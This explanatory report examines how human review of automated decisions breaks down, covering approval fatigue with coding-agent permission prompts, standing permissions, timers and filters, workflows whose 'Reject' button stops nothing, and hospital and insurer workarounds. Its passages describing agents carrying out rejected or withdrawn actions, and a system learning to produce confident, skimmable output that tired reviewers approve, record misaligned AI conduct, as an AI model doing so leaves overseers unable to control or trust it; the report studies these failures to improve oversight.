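The case has reached the plaintiffs' request to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. In August 2026, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs file their brief on 29 October 2026, Cigna oppose it by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs reply by 15 March. An earlier order sets the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are also giving evidence for a similar case in Connecticut. The documents may show how long the doctors spent on claims and what they saw, but no court has yet made a finding on either.

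### Approval fatigue

Cigna's doctors allegedly approved denials in batches. People who approve requests one at a time can also stop examining them because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many mostly harmless requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe bulk approval among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and ask for permission along the way. The user approves one prompt after another so that the agent can continue, and gradually stops paying close attention. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people don't easily switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. A reliable agent makes this worse because its user gets less practice at stepping in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi base their argument on other people's research and don't measure the effect themselves.

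Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether users approve dangerous commands. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, asks the user before it runs a command. In auto mode, an automated check screens the commands instead. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

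The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed.

A human reviewer's job is to catch what the software gets wrong. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught those six, about 5%. The testers weren't reviewing the check's decisions, and 116 is a small sample, but the result doesn't support the hope that people would catch what the software misses.

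The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, that would explain some of the drop. Fatigue during the session also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands near the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or they may not have cared much about a test environment.

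That environment is the experiment's main weakness. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose if a command destroyed it, so they may have been less careful than they are at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But Willison noted that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

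Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users could choose their mode, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, and an AI model graded the harm. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the poor performance of human approval entirely to the test environment.

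The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of prompts. It isn't an estimate of what credit officers would catch, because they read different material and their mistakes affect a particular applicant.

### Permission prompts and plans

In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

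Part of the reason may be that a plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a permission prompt usually shows a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, which is a form of bypass. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products provide the most informative displays, such as plans and marked-up changes, for the approvals that users see least often, and provide less information with the command prompts that dominate daily use.

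The 39% doesn't show that users examine plans well. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to list files. Approving a plan also approves many later actions at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the agent departs from the plan, the user has approved actions they never saw.

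### Why a 97% approval rate proves nothing by itself

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it. Suppose four reviewers each receive 1,000 requests and approve 970.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests received | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Harmful requests approved |
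|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines everything and is always right | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 30 at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| Notices only the most obvious dangers | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Catches every danger but is overcautious | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

All four have the same approval rate. It depends on the share of requests that are harmful (*p*), the share of harmful requests the reviewer rejects (*c*) and the share of harmless requests the reviewer rejects (*f*).

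Approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

One number can't determine three unknowns, but in Anthropic's experiment the researchers could measure *c* directly because they showed each tester a command they knew to be dangerous.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a way to document how far financial firms can rely on their agents. It treats an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if people approve its actions only as a formality. It asks that a claim that a person really controls the agent be supported by approval times, edit and rejection rates, evidence that the reviewer could see what an action would affect, and checks on a sample of reviews.

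Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the work is more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more information. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people have a reason to aim for it.

A high approval rate can also mislead the system's developers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as signs of success and train the system on them. If tired reviewers accept whatever sounds confident, the system may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't demonstrate it. But an organisation that retrains its model on batch approvals would be treating the model's own recommendations as if people had examined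 and agreed with them.

### When bulk approval is legitimate

Grouping can improve a review if the items belong together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes at once, because related actions are easier to judge together. The user still reads the changes. Separate refusals to 50 people aren't a logical unit of work, since each depends on a different person's circumstances.

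Sometimes, though, the same fact decides every case. If a university rejects 50 applications because they arrived after a fixed deadline, an admissions officer can check the whole list by sorting it by arrival time, without reading the personal statements. The officer should still look for exceptions before treating the cases alike, such as an applicant who was late only because the university's website was down.

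PxDx is a harder case. Cigna describes it as a check of codes against fixed coverage policies, but whether a patient needed a test can depend on facts outside the codes. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but according to ProPublica they don't reject claims on medical grounds this way. In opposing a class action, Cigna argues that the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim, which, if true, is also a reason to examine the claims one by one.

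When cases look uniform, the reviewer should open a random sample before approving the group. A small sample can easily miss errors. If five cases in a batch of 50 are wrong, a reviewer who opens five at random has a 58% chance of missing all the wrong ones. Opening 20 reduces that chance to about 7%. A single wrong case in the sample shows that the batch isn't uniform, and is a reason to examine the rest individually.

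The organisation also has to record accurately which applications a person examined. If an admissions officer opened 20 applications and approved the rejection of all 50, the record should identify the 20 and mark the other 30 as exceptions approved without individual examination.

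## Decisions that take effect without the review

A timer also released 900 of the lender's refusals after 24 hours. Bulk approval requires somebody to select the cases and click, but a bypass like this timer can work with no reviewer present. Most bypasses are ordinary software settings or habits that began on a busy day, and people rarely create one to defeat the control.

| Route | Who usually creates it | Why it seems reasonable | What trace it leaves |
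|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | The reviewer, by choosing "don't ask again" | The same harmless request keeps coming back | One real approval, then automatic matches |
| Timer | An administrator or engineer | Cases shouldn't wait forever for an absent reviewer | A release at exactly the time limit |
| Upstream filter | Whoever configures the software | Reviewers can't look at everything | No entry in the review queue |
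| "Reject" button that stops nothing | The person who built the workflow, by mistake | The approval step exists and works when someone approves | A rejection, and an outcome that contradicts it |
| Approval added afterwards | The reviewer or a supervisor | The work was urgent and the file should be complete | An approval dated later than the decision |
| Emergency access | Security staff or senior managers | Waiting could do more harm than skipping the check | A special account or reason code in the log |

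### Standing permissions

When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can usually approve it and stop further prompts of the same kind. Doing this for a project's test command saves a rule that lets the agent run any command that begins the same way, without asking, in every later session on that project. According to Anthropic, teams can also store permission settings with their code, so a developer may be working under rules that a colleague wrote.

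The user did make a decision, but only about one command on one day. The rule matches the command's wording, so it still applies after someone changes the files that the command runs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that each such click adds to what the agent may do without asking. To remove a rule, the user has to go to the settings separately.

In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some time skipped all approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

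Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing a programming language's interpreter, which is nearly as broad because an interpreter can run any code. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removes most of the review. If they refer only to users with a rule, about half did.

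These figures describe settings, not the commands that ran. The 62% includes both people who once turned off the prompt for a single harmless command and people who never see a prompt.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that many users write blanket rules for convenience. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a tool that learns from past approvals when to stop asking could mistake a tired user for a confident one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. The experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable or may just have become impatient.

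The log distinguishes a click from an automatic match only in interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that the log of such a session marks the original click as the user's permanent choice. A later command that matches the saved rule also appears as accepted, but with "config" as the source. Company policies and tools that never need approval get the same label, and the entry doesn't identify which of these applied. An auditor can therefore count the prompts a person answered but can't trace an automatic approval to its rule. In non-interactive sessions, the original choice and every later match have the same label, so even that count is unreliable.

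### Timers

Many companies run access reviews, in which managers periodically decide whether each person still needs an account or permission. In Microsoft's tool, an administrator chooses in advance what happens to the access of anyone who hasn't been reviewed by the deadline. The software can approve it, deny it or follow its own recommendation, according to Microsoft's *Access reviews FAQs*. Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks* gives the example of recommending removal for anyone who hasn't signed in for 30 days. If the reviewers do nothing, the software can both make that recommendation and carry it out.

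No default for unanswered reviews is safe in every case. Tenable's *5.3.3 (L1) Ensure 'Access reviews' for privileged roles are configured*, an item in a security checklist, recommends "No change" when reviewers don't respond. It warns that a wrong setting could remove the roles of emergency accounts, which might lock administrators out when they most need access. But under "No change", an administrator who has moved to another job keeps their privileged roles if no reviewer responds. According to Microsoft's *Perform access review*, a person also keeps their access when the reviewer chooses "Don't know", and the log records that answer.

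For reviews of administrators' roles, Microsoft lists who reviewed each person separately from who applied the result. An auditor should start with who did the review, because the outcome alone doesn't show that anyone made a decision.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has used a timer to close users' reports of harmful posts. It began closing some reviews automatically in early 2020 to reduce reviewers' workload during the pandemic and leave them time for high-risk reports, according to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*. In a later bullying case summarised by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, nobody looked at a user's report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it and the post stayed up. Meta did not decide that the post broke its rules until the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions,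 selected the case.

Human review might not have helped. In the hate speech case that Engadget described, users reported a post six times. Meta's automated systems dismissed four of the reports, and human reviewers found no violation in the other two.

Software can also stop when nobody answers, so that an absent reviewer causes a delay rather than an approval. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, reports that one of them, OpenCode, allows most actions inside a project without approval but rejects a request that needs approval when nobody is there to give it. Claude Code's auto mode prompts the user for help after its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, and it ends the process if there is no user to prompt.

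### Filters before the queue

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes how automated classifiers on social media determine which posts stay up, which come down and which go to a human reviewer. Most organisations with large volumes of cases need something similar, because their reviewers couldn't read them all.

Claude Code's auto mode also lets some actions skip its automated check. Anthropic exempts file reads and edits inside the project, reasoning that developers can inspect the edits later. Users' own narrow rules for skipping the check still apply, but auto mode suspends the broadest ones because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage run unchecked.

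A filter can sort cases by the wrong feature. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 problems with agents, 52 of which involved filters that judged a command by its text. The text was a poor guide to the danger because the same program can do very different things depending on its settings and environment.

A filter that settles cases before they reach reviewers is a bypass if the policy promises a review of every case, but not if the policy openly limits review to the cases that remain. Suppose a housing office refuses 1,000 applications in a month, and a filter settles 600 of them before they reach the review queue. Reviewers carefully examine the other 400. A report based on the queue will show that they reviewed 400 out of 400 cases, although they reviewed only 40% of the refusals. To find the missing 600, an auditor has to start from the refusal letters.

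### When "Reject" stops nothing

A reviewer can read a case properly, click "Reject" and have no effect on what happens next. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents and automated workflows carry out a person's decision. They compared approvals with rejections of the same action and checked what the software had done.

Part of the study used n8n, a tool for building automated processes from linked steps. The researchers started with a collection of 5,606 public workflows and selected 100 with approval steps that they could interpret. Of these, 59 ran to the end and allowed a fair comparison. After a rejection, 55 stopped and four went ahead. Three of the four never checked the reviewer's answer. One of them sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its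 rejection branch, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". The researchers had intercepted the outside services, so nothing reached a real customer.

All four workflows contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only that the step existed would have passed them. Their builders could easily have missed the fault too, because the workflows behaved correctly whenever someone approved. To find it, an auditor has to reject a test case and see what happens.

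Four of the 59 workflows failed (6.8%). This rate isn't an estimate of how often such failures happen in working organisations, because the researchers chose workflows whose logic they could follow and didn't establish whether anyone relied on the four that failed.

In the rest of the study, the software was more likely to leave approved work unfinished than to carry out rejected work. Three language models each handled 100 retail cases, once with an approval and once with a rejection. None carried out a rejected action, but they left seven of the 300 approved cases unfinished. Not all seven were clear mistakes, since in one the model had told the customer about a price difference and asked for confirmation. In another 3,300 runs with approvals only, the models left 68 unfinished.

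When CrewAI, a framework for building agents, resumed work after a pause, it never carried out 336 of 672 approved actions, even though it had saved the approvals. It blocked all 672 rejected actions. The researchers traced the failure to how CrewAI scheduled the remaining steps, and after they repaired the scheduling, it carried out all 672 approved actions. The runs were variations on 42 tasks, so half isn't a typical failure rate.

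Software can record a reviewer's reversal without fully carrying it out. When an official overturns the refusal of a benefit, the software must both hold back the refusal letter and start the payments. If it only holds back the letter, the applicant gets no money even though the record shows a reversal.

Software can also act on an approval after its conditions have failed or the reviewer has withdrawn it. In a banking test of another framework, Agno, the reviewer approved a transfer on condition that enough money stayed in reserve. A second payment then used up the reserve, but the software made the transfer anyway in all four cases tried with each model. In another four cases per model, the reviewer withdrew the transfer, but the software still made it because it acted on the old approval before processing the new instruction.

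### Barcode scanning in hospitals

Hospitals have a longer record of controls that staff work around. Under a barcode system, a nurse scans the drug's package and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The computer compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alert for errors such as the wrong drug or the wrong patient.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings, used an analysis of how the process could fail and examined a month of log data from four of the hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they did steps out of order, such as recording a dose before giving it. In the other seven, they changed the procedure, such as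 by muting the alarm or scanning one package twice instead of scanning two packages.

Some of this was visible in the log, which covered 307,698 doses. Staff documented 10.3% of those doses without a scan that confirmed the drug, and 4.2% of 142,203 patient checks without a confirming scan of the wristband. The system required staff to give a reason each time.

Copied barcodes were harder to find. Staff printed extra copies of patients' wristband codes and attached them to carts, doorjambs, clipboards or their belt rings. A copy has the right patient's code, so scanning it produces a normal record even if the nurse is standing at a supply cupboard and later takes the drug to the wrong bed. Koppel and colleagues list the log among their sources for skipped scans, but for copied wristbands they list only observation, interviews, meetings and the failure analysis. The 4.2% therefore probably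 leaves out most scans of copies.

They also identified 31 causes, which they grouped under technology, tasks, organisation, patients and the physical environment. Batteries died, carts didn't fit through doors, patients chewed their wristbands, and on some packages a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. For 24,620 of the 31,772 doses without a confirming scan, the recorded reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan. For another 5,062, the barcode was missing or unreadable.

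The nurses knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. The study didn't measure how often the workarounds harmed patients, and the reasons in the log are the staff's own explanations.

### Late approvals and emergency access

Some staff gave a drug without scanning it, threw away the packaging and entered the dose later, when it was too late for the system to warn them of a mismatch. Similarly, a supervisor may find an unsigned decision shortly before an audit and sign it. The signature completes the file, but the decision has already affected someone. Reversing the decision would also mean admitting a mistake, which gives the supervisor a reason to agree with it.

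A decision recorded late may still have been reviewed on time. If the approval system breaks down, an official might examine a case on time, write the decision on paper and enter it the next morning. A signature added later just to complete the file could have the same timestamp, so the official should keep the paper note. The timestamp is very weak evidence if staff can type in the date themselves.

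Emergency access is easier to defend. A nurse treating a patient in cardiac arrest shouldn't have to look for a working scanner, and computer systems have "break-glass" accounts for similar reasons. It becomes a problem when people use the emergency route outside emergencies because it's quicker. Each use may leave a clear entry in the log, but a manager will notice the overuse only by comparing the number of uses with the number of emergencies.

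Running Claude Code with permission prompts off may have become routine in this way. Anthropic tells users to do this only in isolated environments, where the agent can't cause damage, yet a quarter of interactive sessions begin with prompts off. That figure doesn't separate out sessions in isolated environments, so some of them may follow the advice.

### Is the control to blame?

Koppel and colleagues found no malice behind any of the workarounds and attributed many to design faults. Technical and organisational causes contributed to all 15 kinds of workaround. The researchers argued that repeating the rules might not help, and that following the policy should almost always be easier than working around it.

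Later research on nurses reaches similar conclusions. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier studies, describes workarounds as responses to operational failures, time pressure, and other factors. According to *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, scanning can easily lose its benefits when the technology fits poorly with clinical work. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which drew on disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals, treats workarounds as information designers need to build better software.

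Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that permission prompts showed them, so users who silence the prompts may be giving up less protection than policy writers assume. A company that forbade standing rules for silencing them would make users answer many more prompts, perhaps without much gain in safety.

A badly designed control can still prevent harm. In one year, 23,828 alerts at the four hospitals with log data apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient, nearly four for every 1,000 checks. If the checks that nurses skipped would have caught mistakes at the same rate, a nurse could skip 50 and still have about an 80% chance of missing no mistakes. A nurse could therefore conclude from experience that skipping is safe, while the occasional mistake would affect a patient who had no say in whether the check was skipped.

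A hidden bypass also makes the design harder to fix. If a nurse scans a copied wristband, the log contains a normal scan, and whoever orders the wristbands doesn't learn that they fall apart. A nurse who gives the drug without a scan and records why also departs from the procedure, but the hospital can count such cases and look for the cause. People who can't follow a control should at least record that they didn't.

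Managers have less excuse than their staff for bypassing a review. A nurse can't redesign a scanner mid-shift, but an administrator who sets a timer to approve unread cases has chosen that result, and could have asked for more reviewers or proposed a narrower policy. Koppel and colleagues recommend coaching staff rather than punishing them when a policy is harder to follow than to avoid. That is sensible for nurses with broken scanners, but coaching reviewers won't help if the timer keeps approving cases before they can open them.

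## Reviews handed to less qualified people

Even if someone opens every file before the decision goes out, that person may not be the reviewer the policy names. At the lender, temporary staff completed 600 reviews under officers' logins.

A real review requires someone who reads the case and knows enough to recognize a wrong decision. When an expert delegates the review to an assistant, often nobody meets both conditions, because the assistant may read every page without the necessary knowledge while the expert doesn't read the case at all.

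| Form | What happens | Conditions it breaks | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread signature | An assistant prepares the case and the expert signs without opening the file | Information and time, because the expert saw only a summary | The expert, who did sign |
| Borrowed login | An assistant decides the case while logged in as the expert | Competence, and authority, because the software allows a reversal that nobody empowered the assistant to make | The expert, who did nothing |
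| Reassigned role | Managers give the reviewer's job to cheaper or newer staff | Competence, and often authority, if new staff don't dare to disagree | The new reviewer, correctly |
| AI check | The reviewer asks another AI tool whether the output is right and accepts its answer | Information and time, because the reviewer saw only a second output | The reviewer |

All four can happen before the decision takes effect, so comparing the times of the approval and the letter won't reveal them.

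### The Aetna testimony

Gillen Washington, a student with a rare immune disorder, was 19 when the US health insurer Aetna refused to cover an infusion. He sued in 2015, and in October 2016 his lawyer took sworn testimony from Jay Ken Iinuma, who had turned down the request. Iinuma was Aetna's medical director for Southern California from March 2012 to February 2015.

The lawyer asked Iinuma whether he ever looked at medical records, and he answered, "No, I did not." He said that nurses read the records and gave him the information he needed, and that he had worked this way throughout his time at the company. As he recalled, Aetna had trained him to do so. CNN broke the story in February 2018 and quoted the exchange at length in *Aetna settles lawsuit at heart of California investigation* (2019).

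By this account, the nurses who had the evidence could only recommend a decision, and Iinuma made it using only what they gave him. He occasionally called a nurse for further details, according to Advisory Board's *Former Aetna medical director says he never reviewed patient records* (2018). A call helps if the doctor suspects that something is missing, but he is less likely to suspect this if a nurse has left out an important fact and the summary still looks complete.

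Iinuma also testified that he knew almost nothing about Washington's disorder and wasn't sure which drug was the usual treatment. Being a qualified doctor didn't make him competent to judge this request, so reading the file might not have been enough.

Aetna said that the lawyer's side had taken the testimony out of context. Healio's *Former Aetna Director's Admission on Decision Process Could Impact Millions* (2018) quotes a company statement that medical records were "an integral part" of its reviews and that it trained medical directors to review all the necessary information available. Aetna also said that Washington's treatment had stopped only because he refused to provide essential blood tests. If that's true, Aetna's refusal to cover the treatment may have been reasonable, but that wouldn't show who had read the records.

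Aetna also released a new sworn statement from Iinuma. According to AJMC's *Connecticut, Colorado, and Washington Join California in Aetna Probe* (2018), he now said that he had read the relevant portions of patients' records, but not the entire records. He said he had understood "medical record" to mean a patient's complete history, which Aetna rarely received.

This explanation is possible, but the original testimony is better evidence of what he did. Iinuma interrupted the lawyer to correct the suggestion that he would need to review records, explaining that the nurse would look through them and pass on details such as lab values. A month later he had the chance to amend the transcript but left those answers unchanged. He made the new statement after the publicity, and Washington's lawyer wasn't there to question him. The testimony is weaker evidence about Aetna's other doctors, although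 Iinuma did attribute the practice to his training.

A medical director's workload may explain why a company would want nurses to do the reading. ProPublica cites court testimony from a case involving Aetna that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year. If the director works 2,000 hours a year, that leaves 12 minutes per case. A doctor can check a summary against a lab report in that time, but probably can't read a long file.

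California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, opened an investigation into Aetna in February 2018. In *Insurance Commissioner Dave Jones issues statement confirming Aetna investigation* (California Department of Insurance, 2018), he said that denying coverage without a physician reviewing medical records could violate the law. Colorado, Washington and Connecticut soon began their own investigations.

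The court never decided whether Iinuma's reviews were adequate. The judge, angered by the media attention, postponed the trial, and the two sides settled in late March 2019 before it began. They didn't disclose the terms, and Aetna's parent company said settlements were "by no means an admission of wrongdoing". California's insurance department was still investigating a month later.

### Radiologists who signed other people's readings

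Two American radiology cases provide firmer evidence of reviewers signing without reading, because one ended in a conviction and the other in an admission. Both involved companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. A radiologist was supposed to look at the images and sign a report of the findings.

A radiologist named Reddy, who was also the company's president, signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months. Computer records showed that he viewed the images fewer than 5,900 times, according to AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology firm executive convicted of fraud*. Even if each viewing was for a different report, he looked at the images for less than 9% of the reports he signed. Assistants who weren't doctors did most of the viewing.

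Employees also signed dozens of reports electronically in his name, using his password on his instructions, while he was on a plane without internet access. The court sentenced him to four years and six months in prison (AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology firm exec headed to jail*).

The second company, The Radiology Group, used contractors in India to draft reports for radiologists in the United States. It paid $3.1 million to settle a federal lawsuit. The company and its chief executive admitted that they had failed to ensure a "meaningful and adequate review" of the drafts (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that one of the company's radiologists issued more than 100,000 reports and often approved and signed reports on CT scans in under 30 seconds.

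Having someone else draft a report can be a sensible way to save a radiologist's time. But the radiologist still has to look at the images, because a well-written draft can leave out a tumour that its writer didn't notice.

### Borrowed logins in hospitals

Reddy told his employees to use his password, but hospital staff also share logins for much more ordinary reasons. In *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), Hassidim, Korach and colleagues asked medical staff whether a colleague had ever given them a login for the patient records system. Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes, including all 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 38 of the 66 nurses. The 171 who gave a number had received 814 logins in total, an average of nearly five each.

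The sample wasn't random. The researchers sent the survey, which was in Hebrew, to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical staff. They estimate that about 2,500 people saw it, but only 300 began it. People who had shared logins, or who worried about privacy, may have been more willing to answer. If none of the people who ignored the survey had ever received a colleague's login, the true share among all 2,500 would be about 9%. The survey is good evidence that many staff were familiar with the practice, but 73.6% isn't a reliable estimate for hospitals in general.

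It also covered more than delegated review. A doctor who borrowed a login once, years ago, to look up a blood test counts the same as one who regularly approves prescriptions under a colleague's name.

The reasons people gave for borrowing logins are more useful for designing a control. Among students, 77% said they needed the system for their work but had no account, compared with 28% of other staff. Among interns, 69% said their permissions didn't let them do their duties, compared with 24% of everyone else. Hassidim and colleagues point out that Israeli medical students can change departments every week, but registering for an account is slow. Understaffed wards also pass tasks to junior staff without giving them the permissions they need. Nurses had borrowed fewer logins, perhaps because their duties were more clearly defined, their permissions matched those duties, and they could hand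 anything else to a doctor.

People are less willing to admit this in person. In the hospital interviews reported in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most interviewees denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. One physician imagined a busy colleague being asked by phone whether a patient could have a drug and answering, "Just fix it, I'm busy". If the caller then orders the drug under that colleague's login, the log will show an order from a doctor who barely considered it.

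Stricter login checks might not stop this. Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff may leave smart cards for each other just as they share passwords, and that fingerprint checks could lead them to go back to using paper. If a junior employee has to do a task but has no account that permits it, somebody will find a way round the check.

### Giving the job to someone else

An organisation can also change who holds the reviewer's job. A bank's policy might promise review by "a credit officer", a title originally given to people with ten years of lending experience. After a round of cuts, managers give the title to new recruits with two days of training. Each recruit uses their own login, so the log is accurate, and the policy's wording hasn't changed. But the recruits catch fewer mistakes, and those on probation may hesitate to contradict a model that senior managers bought.

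Aetna's California health plan outsources decisions about whether some treatments are medically necessary to medical groups, but remains responsible for overseeing them. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Final Report Non-Routine Survey of Aetna Health of California Inc* (2019) examined four of these groups. Aetna hadn't audited two of them because a national body had accredited them. For one, Aetna's auditor had signed a worksheet marked "auto credit", but there was no evidence that anybody had reviewed the group's files.

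The department took a random sample of 65 denials from the four groups. In 15, all from one group, the letter to the doctor who had requested the treatment lacked the name or telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial. Aetna's audit form had no field for these details, so an audit using it could have missed the problem. In 40 cases, the letter gave no clinical reason based on the patient's condition. Aetna said it had updated the form and would audit every group from May 2019, but the department hadn't yet seen any results.

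This finding came from a periodic survey of the health plan, not from the investigations into Iinuma's testimony. The missing names didn't prove that the reviewers were unqualified, but they made it harder for the requesting doctor to check the reviewers' qualifications, which a group's accreditation doesn't establish.

Connecticut examiners later sampled 178 of Aetna's reviews from 2019 and found two appeal letters that gave the wrong credentials for the reviewing physician, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of Aetna Life Insurance Company* (2021). Aetna also lacked sufficient documentation for the regulator to review. It paid a $16,000 fine for these and other faults without admitting or denying them. Two letters are too few to suggest a pattern, but a patient who reads that a specialist considered an appeal has no easy way to check.

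### Asking another AI tool

A reviewer who is short of time can paste a case into an AI assistant, ask whether the recommendation looks right and approve it if the answer is yes. The reviewer may be competent and have full authority, but uses neither, because they read the assistant's answer instead of the evidence.

Scientific peer review provides some evidence that people do this. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written the full text of about 21% of the reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Such detectors can be wrong, and some of those reviewers may have read the paper carefully and let AI write up their opinion. The estimate suggests that many reviewers were willing to hand over at least the writing, but it doesn't measure how many also let AI judge the paper.

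A second tool can catch mistakes. How many it catches depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for software security, and it applies equally to loan decisions. Let *b* be the chance that the first system gets a particular case wrong, and *t* the chance that the checker would miss the error. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is:

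E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first part is the average error rate multiplied by the average miss rate. The second part, the covariance, is positive if the checker tends to miss errors in the same cases that the first system tends to get wrong.

For example, a bank's model and a second AI tool might both be worse at judging self-employed applicants, whose income is irregular. Half of the applicants in this example are self-employed.

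| Applicants | Model is wrong | Tool misses an error | Error gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Self-employed | 18% | 35% | 6.3% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 3.2% |

A manager who multiplied the two averages would expect errors to get through in 20 of every 1,000 applications. The real number is 32, and nearly all of these errors affect the self-employed.

Ghanem argues that this is likely when both tools come from the same model family or learned from similar data. Buying the second tool from another vendor may not prevent it, because vendors train on overlapping public text. He cites research that found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges favour their own writing. His broader claim, that AI systems which write, defend and test software will fail together, is still a hypothesis.

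People share blind spots too. In an experiment that Ghanem describes, independently written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. So replacing the tool with a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

A different kind of check often helps more than a second opinion from a similar model. A simple program that adds up the deposits in an applicant's bank statements can catch a misread income without relying on the model's assumptions about self-employed people. It can't check whether the bank's income rule is sensible, so someone responsible for the rule has to judge that. An AI assistant can also help a reviewer without replacing the review, for instance by pointing to the page that shows a debt as repaid, as long as the reviewer reads that page and doesn't assume the assistant found everything.

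### When delegation is sound

Experts are scarce, and a rule that they must personally read everything can produce the 12-minute cases that make unread signatures tempting. An organisation can delegate reviews without weakening the control if it meets four requirements:

1. The delegate is competent for this task, as shown by results on cases with known answers.
2. A written scope lists which cases the delegate may decide and which must go back to the expert.
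3. The expert regularly examines a random sample of the delegate's cases, using the original files.
4. The record names the person who did the work.

The delegate also needs enough time and the power to stop a wrong decision. Without that power, the delegate is only preparing the case, and the expert still has to review it.

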